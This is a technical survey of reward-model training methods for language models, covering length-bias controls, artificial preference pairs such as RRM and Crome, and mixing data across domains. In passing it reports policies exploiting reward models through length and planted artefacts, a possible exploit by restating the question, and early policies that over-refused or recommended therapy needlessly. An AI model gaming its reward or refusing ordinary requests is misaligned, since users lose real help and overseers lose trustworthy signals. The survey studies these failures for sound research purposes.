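All these controls risk removing a preference for longer answers that annotators had good reason to hold. For example, a request for a simple explanation may need a longer answer than a request for one fact. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested balancing and ODIN on WebGPT. It reports the failure rate, which is the share of pairs that the reward model ordered wrongly, separately for "length-sensitive" questions, where annotators favoured the longer response, and "length-neutral" ones.

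| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues describe the results for balancing and ODIN as overcorrection. Part of the increase in length-sensitive failures comes from how they formed the groups, which was by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Any model that stops using length will do worse on pairs where annotators preferred the longer response, whether or not they were right to. The ordinary model failed on 64.2% of "neutral" questions, which is worse than guessing and suggests that annotators preferred the shorter response in many of those pairs.

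As in the linear length example, the lower overall accuracy shows that length helped predict the labels, but not that the longer answers were better.

Bu and colleagues' alternative, adaptive length bias mitigation, keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

score = quality score + w(prompt) · length score

Suppose a detailed reply has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.8, while a brief one has 1.2 and 0.2. If the weight on length, w, is 0.5, the detailed reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. If w is zero, the brief one scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. Because w can change which reply scores higher, the model can learn that fiction readers and programmers want different lengths.

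The adaptive model was one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary one. If the test set was about as large as the 1,600 WebGPT pairs that Singhal and colleagues held out, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The adaptive model's advantage over balancing and ODIN is larger.

In a further test on four Reddit communities, Bu and colleagues lengthened the chosen responses and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. The adaptive model's sensitivity to length followed the differences in human preferences between communities more closely than ODIN's did. This result supports the method's central claim better than the small gain in overall accuracy does.

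They also trained policies, and GPT-4o compared the responses with those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The ordinary policy averaged 261 tokens and the starting model 198, so balancing made responses much shorter than before reinforcement learning. The printed percentages are consistent with a test of 100 prompts. At that size, balancing's loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the adaptive model's lead of nine wins could easily be. Li and colleagues later included the adaptive method in their comparison. Its policy averaged 63.9 on the nine benchmarks, only 0.6 points above the policy trained with Skywork's reward model.

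Bu and colleagues acknowledge that policies didn't exploit length with every model and dataset they tried, so a developer should confirm that the problem exists before adding a length control.

### Accuracy, correlation and policy quality

These studies use several measures of success, and a control can improve one while worsening another.

| Study | Agreement with labels | Link between score and length | Policy quality |
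|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Three datasets | Correlation within prompts | Simulated annotators |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not the main measure | Not the main measure | AlpacaEval 2 and other model-judged tests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Split by which response was longer | Average score at each length | GPT-4 judgements and other benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | RM-Bench | Correlation across responses | Nine benchmarks and model judgements |
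| Bu and colleagues | Split by length preference | Rank correlation | GPT-4o judgements |

Singhal and colleagues found that balancing Stack lowered the reward model's accuracy by eight points, but the resulting policy beat the one trained on the original data 57% of the time. Responses from the policy trained on balanced data averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. In Bu and colleagues' test, the same control on WebGPT gave a worse policy. One plausible reason for the difference is that Stack's labels contained other patterns that the reward model could learn once length stopped predicting the winner.

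A lower correlation between reward and length doesn't guarantee shorter responses. Adding random pairs to RLCD kept accuracy at 80% and reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43. The policy trained on that reward model still wrote longer responses than the ordinary policy (112 tokens against 94) and won only 44% of comparisons with it.

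## Experiments on adding artificial pairs

The random pairs that Singhal and colleagues added to their data are the simplest form of augmentation, which keeps the real comparisons and adds artificial pairs in which a feature does not predict the label. Balancing instead discards real comparisons until the feature stops predicting the label.

Suppose each of 100 pairs has one response with bold type and one without, and the bold response wins 70 times. As in the length example, a reward model that could detect only bold type would score the bold response 0.85 higher. Adding 40 pairs in which the plain response wins would reduce this bonus to zero. Adding 100 ties would reduce it only to 0.41, and 300 ties to 0.20, because the original pairs still favour bold.

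Artificial pairs are cheap only if no annotator has to be paid to label them. One way to avoid this is to pair a response to the prompt with a response written for a different prompt, and label the second one worse, since it nearly always is.

### Matching responses to prompts

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reward models could recognise such mismatches. Its benchmark, Contrast Instructions, uses similar prompts with different answers, such as one about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and another about those in additive models. The reward model has to pick the right response for a prompt, or the right prompt for a response.

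| | Right response for a prompt | Right prompt for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| With both remedies | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures come from three of the researchers, who voted on 100 examples. Picking a prompt requires comparing across prompts, and ordinary training leaves part of that comparison arbitrary. But the 7-billion-parameter models did little better than guessing even when picking a response, which requires no such comparison. Each of their training pairs contained two relevant responses, so training did little to teach them to check relevance.

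One remedy replaced words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averaged each score with the scores of similar training examples. With synonym replacement alone, accuracy at picking responses rose to 56.5%. The small gain makes sense because swapping synonyms doesn't create any pairs in which relevance decides the label.

### The robust reward model

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, created pairs of that kind by exchanging responses between records. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

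- The prompt and both responses determine S, which measures how much better one response meets the prompt's needs.
- The two responses alone determine A, which measures their difference in artefacts such as length, bold type and stock openings.
- S affects the preference label, and A may affect it too.

Ordinary data can't always show whether A directly affects the label. If better responses always use more bold type, S and A rise together, and a model can fit the labels with either one.

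The method labels new pairs according to which responses were written for the prompt. For example, suppose there are three records: the tablecloth question, with its ice-and-iron and hot-wash replies; a request for a sonnet, with a good and a bad sonnet; and a question about Australia's capital, with the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney". With the tablecloth question as the prompt, the six responses form 15 pairs.

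| Responses compared | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the tablecloth record | 1 | The original winner |
| One from the tablecloth record, one borrowed | 8 | The tablecloth reply wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

For the prompt about wax, "Use a hot wash" beats "Canberra" and both sonnets, even though it lost its original comparison. "Canberra" and "Sydney" tie because neither helps with wax. Each of the three prompts gives 15 pairs, for 45 in total. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice to give every record two random partners. They keep only the 15 pairs that use the record's own prompt, one of which is the original, so each record adds 14 new pairs.

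Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, which would produce 9.8 million new ones. Most of the new pairs would be too easy to teach the model anything, so they scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. A tie, for instance, was kept only if the model gave one response a probability of 0.7 or more. The final set had 2.4 million pairs including the originals, which implies that about 35% of the tested pairs were kept.

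Both reward models were trained from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google language model, and take the two responses together in one input. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect mathematics and code less. That would explain why the Reasoning score didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points. The robust model also trained on 3.4 times as many examples, and no control received the same amount of extra training on other data. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average rose by only 1.2 points.

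### Policies and planted artefacts

To test the effect on policies, Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. They also trained a policy with ODIN, which uses two output heads to separate quality from length. MT-Bench scores both turns of a short conversation.

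| Reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| Robust | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| Robust, without ties | 8.44 | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, while the uncorrected rate rose by about two. Most of the length-controlled improvement therefore reflects answers that were 29% shorter but won about as often. Best-of-64 sampling showed a clearer gain in quality, since the uncorrected rate rose from 57.62% to 63.03% while average length fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

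ODIN, which controls only length, did slightly better than the robust model on MT-Bench overall, mainly because it scored higher on the second turn. The robust model did better on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the ties hardly changed any result and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, so most of the benefit probably came from the pairs with one borrowed response.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of chosen responses, then retrained both reward models. They sampled 8 or 64 new responses per prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them, and counted how often the top-scoring response contained it. If the phrase did not affect a reward model's scores, the top-scoring response would contain it about as often as the sampled responses did. If the model always scored responses with the phrase above those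 without it, adding the phrase to 5% of responses would put it in the top-scoring response for about 34% of prompts with 8 samples and 96% with 64.

The robust model selected responses containing the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, and a similar test with a planted emoji gave the same result. The phrase was added at random, so it was unrelated to quality, and the reward model could ignore it without becoming less accurate. Length is a harder case because longer responses are often more complete.

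### Relevance is not the same as quality

A response borrowed from another prompt loses because it is off topic, so training on these pairs teaches the reward model to check relevance. This is useful, but two candidate responses from a modern language model are usually both relevant, and the added pairs contain no new judgements about which of two relevant responses is better.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim to prove that training on the combined data removes the arrow from artefacts to the label. Their proof is that such an arrow would contradict the independence in the added pairs. One of its two conditions is that artefacts and labels are independent once the responses are known. If the responses fully determine the artefacts, this condition holds whether or not the arrow exists.

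The original pairs also remain in the training data, and artefacts still predict their labels. Suppose a reward model gives 10 points to any on-topic response, plus one point if that response uses bold type. Every borrowed response scores zero, so the ties hold, and every on-topic response beats every borrowed one. But when two on-topic responses are equally good, the model still prefers the one with bold type, and best-of-n sampling requires this kind of choice.

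The claim therefore holds only if the network treats artefacts the same way in on-topic and off-topic responses. Even then, ties shrink an artefact's weight without removing it, as in the bold-type example. The shorter policy responses suggest that much of what real networks learn about artefacts from off-topic responses does transfer to on-topic ones, but this is an experimental finding that the graph does not imply.

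The labelling rules can also produce wrong labels. *RRM* acknowledges in an appendix that an unsafe rejected response becomes "chosen" when paired with a harmless one from another record, and that a safe and an unsafe response can be labelled a tie. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request, but if it comes from another record, the rules mark it as worse than a harmful answer written for the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering the new pairs with a safety model or with AI feedback.

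### Crome: changing one quality at a time

A borrowed response differs from the chosen one in almost every way, so the pair can't isolate accuracy or completeness. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to make smaller changes. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a prompt and its responses and names five qualities that matter, such as accuracy and completeness.
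2. It makes the chosen response worse in one quality, or the rejected response better in one, while trying to change nothing else.
3. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is labelled "chosen".
4. For neutral pairs, two responses to the same prompt are placed under an unrelated prompt and labelled a tie.
5. A filter like the one in *RRM* removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly.

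In the tablecloth example, Gemini might cut the ironing step from the better reply. The resulting pair would show that this step matters, which a comparison with a sonnet could not show. But the shorter reply loses, so training on the pair also rewards length. The neutral pairs are meant to correct this by presenting both versions as replies to the sonnet request and labelling them a tie.

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and finished with about 3.5 times as many. The table shows results averaged over three training runs of a 9-billion-parameter pairwise model. reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways that shouldn't change the winner, such as paraphrasing them or adding typing errors. The benchmark's data wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description.

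| Test | Ordinary | Robust (*RRM*) | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% |
| RewardBench average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| Chat Hard | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
| reWordBench | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% |

Crome did slightly worse on held-out pairs from its own dataset and much better elsewhere. One would expect this if the original labels reward artefacts that don't help on other data. With the Bradley-Terry loss, Crome's RewardBench lead over *RRM* shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and it did worse on Chat Hard.

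Part of Crome's advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge. Deciding which change makes an answer inaccurate requires knowledge of the subject, and *RRM* uses no outside model for this. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller open model, Crome's lead over *RRM* fell to 2.6 points on RewardBench, and on reWordBench it fell from 8.0 to 3.2. They take the remaining lead as evidence that the causal method itself helps, but it could also come from knowledge that the 27-billion-parameter rewriter has and the 9-billion-parameter reward model lacks.

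The Crome experiments tested policies only with best-of-n sampling. On RewardBench prompts with 32 samples, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection to *RRM*'s in 45% of cases and *RRM*'s in 22%, and the rest were ties. On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome, 41.7% with *RRM* and 42.1% with the ordinary reward model. With only two samples, all three rates were between 32% and 33%, so attack success rose with more samples for every reward model, but it rose least with Crome.

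### Neutral pairs that differ in style

Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that keep the original prompt. One version paraphrases a response and labels the two wordings a tie. Another rewrites the rejected response to match the quality of the chosen one while keeping its own style.

These ties address the weakness in the *RRM* argument because both responses are on topic. A reward model that rewards bold type only in relevant responses would get these ties wrong. But the ties depend on the rewriting model's accuracy. If a paraphrase drops a fact, the reward model learns from the tie that the fact doesn't matter.

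Adding any kind of neutral pair gave better results than training on quality rewrites alone. Ties under an unrelated prompt gave the best RewardBench average, while matching the rejected response's quality to the chosen one gave the best reWordBench average. The second result fits the purpose of reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes to relevant responses affect the ranking. Srivastava and colleagues chose unrelated prompts for the main method because this option requires no further rewriting.

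Their theorem shows that, with ideal rewrites, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant features. It doesn't show which pairs are best. It also assumes that changing a quality such as completeness never changes an irrelevant feature such as length, but rewriting for completeness does change length, which is why the neutral pairs exist.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

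Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well a response reveals its prompt and include that measurement in the loss, instead of adding preference pairs. A reader could guess from the ice-and-iron reply alone that the question was about wax, and polite padding would not make the guess easier.

Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. A linear decoder learns to predict the prompt's embedding from features that a sparse autoencoder finds in each response. The four responses share a prompt but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common. Its squared error measures how poorly a response reveals the prompt. The reward model's loss becomes

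loss = −ln σ(score of chosen − score of rejected + k · (error of chosen − error of rejected))

The extra term works like Llama 2's margin when the chosen response has the smaller error, and narrows the required score gap when the chosen response has the larger one. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' length term, it isn't applied again when the reward model is used, so in theory the final score equals the ordinary score minus k times the error.

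The decoder preferred original responses to longer or more flattering rewrites in 87.7% of 300 pairs. With one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and with four times as many prompts it was 83.3%, so the variety of responses mattered more than the amount of data. Using ordinary embeddings instead of sparse features lowered the figure to 74.7%.

When the same decoder compared chosen with rejected responses, it picked the chosen one only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the measurement complements human labels. The result also means that the measurement can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one on the same topic, and it weakens their causal argument, which assumes that chosen responses usually reveal the prompt better.

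They trained reward models on 70,000 pairs from the collection used in *RRM* and applied the extra term only in the second of two epochs. The *RRM* column shows results from their own rerun of that method.

| Category | Ordinary | Robust (*RRM*) | Prompt decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 97.21% | 94.69% |
| Chat Hard | 63.37% | 67.98% | 68.86% |
| Safety | 89.73% | 80.95% | 88.24% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 91.40% | 89.87% |
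| Average, weighted by number of pairs | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

With a 2-billion-parameter model, *RRM* scored 75.51% against 74.54%. Lu and colleagues also chose k by comparing RewardBench scores, so the reported scores probably overstate how well the method would do on new data. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.31% to 49.94%.

A refusal contains little information about a harmful prompt, so the method can penalise safe answers. To limit this, Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which affects about 7% of pairs. When they raised this threshold to 1.0 for the smaller model, so that the term would rarely switch off, average accuracy fell to 69.74%, below the ordinary model's 75.50%.

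The printed value of k, 64,000, is also hard to interpret. In the paper's example about tacos, a response and its padded rewrite differ in error by 0.0054, which would change the required score gap by about 346. Ordinary gaps are a few points, so the training code probably scales the error differently.

In another test with rewritten responses, the ordinary model split 25% to 75% between long and short versions of the same answer, while the new model split almost evenly. The new model also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted in 64.2% of pairs, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model. The method therefore seems to teach relevance, as borrowed responses do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false. A policy might also exploit the new model by restating the question.

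### What each addition can teach

| Addition | What it can teach | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic response against a borrowed one | Relevance matters more than style | Which of two relevant responses is better |
| Tie between two off-topic responses | Style earns nothing in an irrelevant response | Whether style earns anything in a relevant one |
| Rewrite that changes one quality | That quality matters | Whether features that changed with it matter |
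| Tie between two styles of one answer | Those styles don't matter | Styles that the rewriter didn't vary |
| Prompt-decoder term | Responses should reflect the prompt | Whether they are correct |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses flipped pairs, which add a feature to the rejected response. Unlike ties, these pairs train the reward model to penalise the feature.

Repeat tests of *RRM* show which of its gains are reliable. The four comparisons below all use 9-billion-parameter models and give the percentage-point change from an ordinary reward model.

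| Test of *RRM* | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Chat Hard scores improved in every test, but Safety and Reasoning scores rose in some tests and fell in others. The tests used different training data, and Lu and colleagues had to replace the tie labels with a penalty on the squared score difference. Developers can therefore expect artificial pairs to help with difficult chat pairs, but would need to check safety separately.

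### Artefacts from the rewriting model

Rewriting can introduce new artefacts. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work finding that language models also change things they weren't asked to change, for example by making text more formal or removing HTML tags. One of their own examples shows a more serious error, which Gemini made when asked to make an answer about global warming less concise. The original said that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but Gemini added that the sunlight "is reflected back" once the trees are gone. The rewrite contradicts itself, so the pair no longer isolates conciseness.

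The choice of qualities also affects what the reward model learns. For the same prompt, Gemini listed format and conciseness among the qualities that determine the reward. Format was relevant because the user had asked for a table, but a developer trying to remove a formatting bias would need to check such lists. Pairs that penalise a wordier answer teach the reward model to prefer shorter answers, while pairs that reward a more complete one often teach it to prefer longer answers.

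Crome has some protection against learning Gemini's writing style. Gemini's rewrites are preferred when they improve a response and rejected when they damage one, so the style would not predict the label if there were equal numbers of each. The filter can upset this balance. If the ordinary reward model already favors Gemini's style, it will judge many pairs with improved responses correctly, and the filter will drop them. It will misjudge more of the pairs with damaged responses, and the filter will keep those. The remaining pairs could then train the reward model to penalize Gemini's style.

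After filtering, a developer can check for this by counting how often the rewritten response wins. Another precaution is to rewrite both responses in a pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did in their tests.

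## Experiments on mixing domains

Suppose a developer combines 1,000 coding pairs with 1,000 chat pairs. The longer response won 200 of the coding pairs and 800 of the chat pairs. That is half of the total, so a check on the combined data would find no length imbalance. But a reward model could still match 80% of the labels, without judging any content, by picking the shorter response for code and the longer one for chat.

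That model would score the longer response 1.39 higher in chat and 1.39 lower in code, which reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. A model that could learn only a single length preference for all prompts would give length no weight, because the opposite preferences in the two domains cancel out. Most networks can tell code from chat, so the developer has to check the balance within each domain. Discarding pairs to balance each domain would keep 400 of each kind and lose the other 1,200.

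This pattern is milder in real datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports that the chosen response was longer in 59% of Anthropic's helpful pairs and 43% of its harmless ones. In an equal mixture of the two, the chosen response would be longer in 51% of pairs, which looks nearly balanced. Yet picking the longer response for helpful prompts and the shorter one for harmless prompts would match about 58% of the labels.

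A length imbalance within a domain may be justified, since programmers may have good reasons to want short answers. The check shows where a reward model could use length, but the developer still has to decide whether it should.

### What pooling changes

Annotators in different domains can mean different things by "better". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of conversations between Anthropic's crowd workers and a model. In the first, workers picked the more helpful response. In the second, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which became the rejected one for training. "I can't answer that" would usually be rejected in the first set and preferred in the second.

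Even when annotators agree on what "better" means, length can correlate positively with their preferences in one domain and negatively in another, as in the opening example. The correlation also reverses between datasets for other features, such as jokes and refusals.

Domains also differ in how noisy their labels are. Suppose pairs with the same measured difference in quality get the expected label 90% of the time in mathematics and 65% of the time in creative writing. The score differences that fit these rates are 2.20 for mathematics and 0.62 for writing. A model with one shared weight, trained on equal numbers of each, would use 1.24 for both, making it underconfident about mathematics and overconfident about writing. Fitting each domain separately would avoid this, but the larger score differences in mathematics would cause larger policy updates in that domain. The version of GRPO that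 divides each score by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in scale.

The average score can differ between domains too. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, reports different averages for general, text-rich and reasoning tasks. A shift in score that depends only on the prompt can produce such differences, so they aren't evidence that the responses in one domain were better.

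### Cross-prompt pairs between domains

In a cross-prompt comparison, the domain itself can predict the winner. If coding responses beat chat responses in 700 of 1,000 such pairs, a model can match 70% of the labels by adding 0.85 to the score of every coding response.

When this bonus depends only on the prompt, it cancels in best-of-n sampling. But the model might detect code from the response instead. It could then give the bonus to a chat reply that contains an unnecessary code block, which would change the ranking within a prompt.

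Equalising the number of wins for each domain removes the shortcut, but it also removes evidence about how the two domains' scores compare, which is often the reason for collecting cross-domain pairs. When scores don't need to be comparable across domains, the developer could instead pair prompts from the same domain. Sun and colleagues' simulations drew both prompts from the same dataset, and no controlled test appears to have varied the share of cross-domain pairs.

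### Anthropic's helpful and harmless mixtures

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of helpful and harmless comparisons. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, and the helpful share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below the 50% or so expected from guessing on the other kind. This means that features the models had learned to reward, such as refusing, tended to appear in the rejected responses in the other data.

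Larger models were less sensitive to the ratio. They were also less sensitive to weights on the loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first classify the data and then score it according to its type. This would explain the result, because fitting each domain separately reduces the trade-off between them.

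Anthropic's collection method probably made this classification easier. Helpfulness conversations continued from the more helpful response, and harmlessness conversations continued from the more harmful one. After the first turn, the conversation history alone would often be enough to identify which set a pair came from.

Mixing domains didn't always hurt performance. When Bai and colleagues combined the helpful and harmless data with comparisons of summaries, large models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore seems to come from their conflicting labels rather than from mixing tasks. Reward models trained on the helpful-harmless mixture were slightly underconfident, while those trained only on helpful data were well calibrated.

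The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness also mattered in policy training. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policies had over-optimised harmlessness, which a policy can achieve simply by refusing, and under-optimised helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed this.

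### Llama 2's separate reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts from its safety data and open datasets. The safety model's mixture was 90% Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmless data, and 10% helpfulness data. Including the helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe.

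| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic helpful | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic harmless | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| OpenAI summaries | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 80.0% | 65.2% |

Each model did best on its own kind of data. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety pairs, while the safety model was 7.0 points behind the helpfulness model on Meta's helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model may have done so well on safety because its training data was mixed.

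*Llama 2* argues that separate models make the task easier, because a single model would have to distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones as well as rank responses. The comparison includes no single model trained on all the data, so it doesn't test this argument.

During policy training, Meta gave a response its safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the safety score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, the safety model caught 55% of unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. If a dangerous prompt isn't tagged, many unsafe responses to it could therefore be scored on helpfulness alone.

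The rule can also compare scores from different models within one prompt. Suppose an untagged prompt has an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10, and a safe but useless response with a safety score of 0.90 and a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule uses the safety score for the first response and the helpfulness score for the second, so the unsafe response ranks higher, at 0.10 to 0.05.

### InternLM2's domain prompts

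The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs from fields including dialogue, poetry, coding and mathematics. Its developers used a different system prompt for each kind of preference. When they trained the policy, they put the matching system prompt before each conversation that the reward model scored, but did not give it to the policy.

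In the opening example, a "coding" prompt would let the model identify which relation between length and preference to use. This can help when the annotators' standard isn't clear from the user's request. The model can still use length as a shortcut, though, and the prompt may even make it easier to learn a separate length rule for each domain.

The developers also kept scores between −5 and 5 with a penalty that grows near those bounds. Like the sum-to-zero penalty, this penalty limits differences in score level between domains only by convention.

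The report claims that domain prompts let one model handle conflicting preferences without losing accuracy. Its description of the method includes no comparison with the same model trained without the prompts, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

### WorldPM and transfer from forum votes

More recent experiments tested how far preferences from one source transfer to others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on votes from public forums. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and also trained one on StackExchange's mathematics board alone.

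| Test | Mathematics board | All of StackExchange | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 62.9% | 62.8% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| Objective tasks | 62.0% | 62.1% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| RMB | 75.0% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.4% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| RM-Bench | 75.0% | 72.5% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels mainly from GPT-4. Training only on mathematics worked about as well as training on all of StackExchange, even on general chat. Switching to a different forum changed the results much more. Topic diversity may therefore matter less than the quality of answers and votes, although the forums differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

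Wang and colleagues then trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. The effect of extra data depended on the kind of preference they tested:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response contains a planted error or drifts off topic, loss fell steadily at every model size.
- On objective tests, where a program or known answer determines the winner, the 72-billion-parameter model improved across all the tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some but got worse on others, including a difficult science test. The smallest model improved on none.
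- On subjective tests, based on Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's judgements, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the subjective result. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, but some judges in the subjective tests still favoured both. After controlling for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but extra data still didn't help.

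The training curves show that the model came to rely less on length. Early in training, its accuracy was 82% on validation pairs where people preferred the longer response and 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the longer-preferred pairs and rose on the shorter-preferred ones. Large-scale training may have improved the model's measure of quality, and in the earlier linear example, a better measure of quality reduces the weight on length.

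Starting from WorldPM also changed the results of training on smaller preference datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 72-billion-parameter model after controlling for style.

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Code, RM-Bench | +8.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
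| Mathematics, RM-Bench | +4.9 | +4.1 | −1.6 |
| Planted flaws, OffsetBias | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

WorldPM helped most when the second dataset was small, and its benefits for code and mathematics didn't extend reliably to harmlessness. More preference data wasn't always better. Without WorldPM, accuracy on RMB's harmlessness test was 69.4% after training on HelpSteer2 but 60.5% after training on RLHFlow, which is more than 100 times as large.

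### Public data mixtures

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared training data from Skywork and Tulu. Skywork's data was particularly useful for safety and for keeping responses on topic, while Tulu's was better for factual accuracy. Training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone, whichever language model the reward model started from. A combined dataset usually contains more pairs, so size may explain some of this gain. On mathematics, the choice of starting model mattered far more than the preference data.

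*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of many public datasets and evaluated the models on seven benchmarks. Results for four of the datasets show that training on a single dataset can produce a model that does well on one benchmark but poorly overall.

| Training data | Arena votes | Correctness | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mixture | 63.1 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
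| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Arena, 100,000 pairs | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Code pairs | 58.1 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 61.6 |

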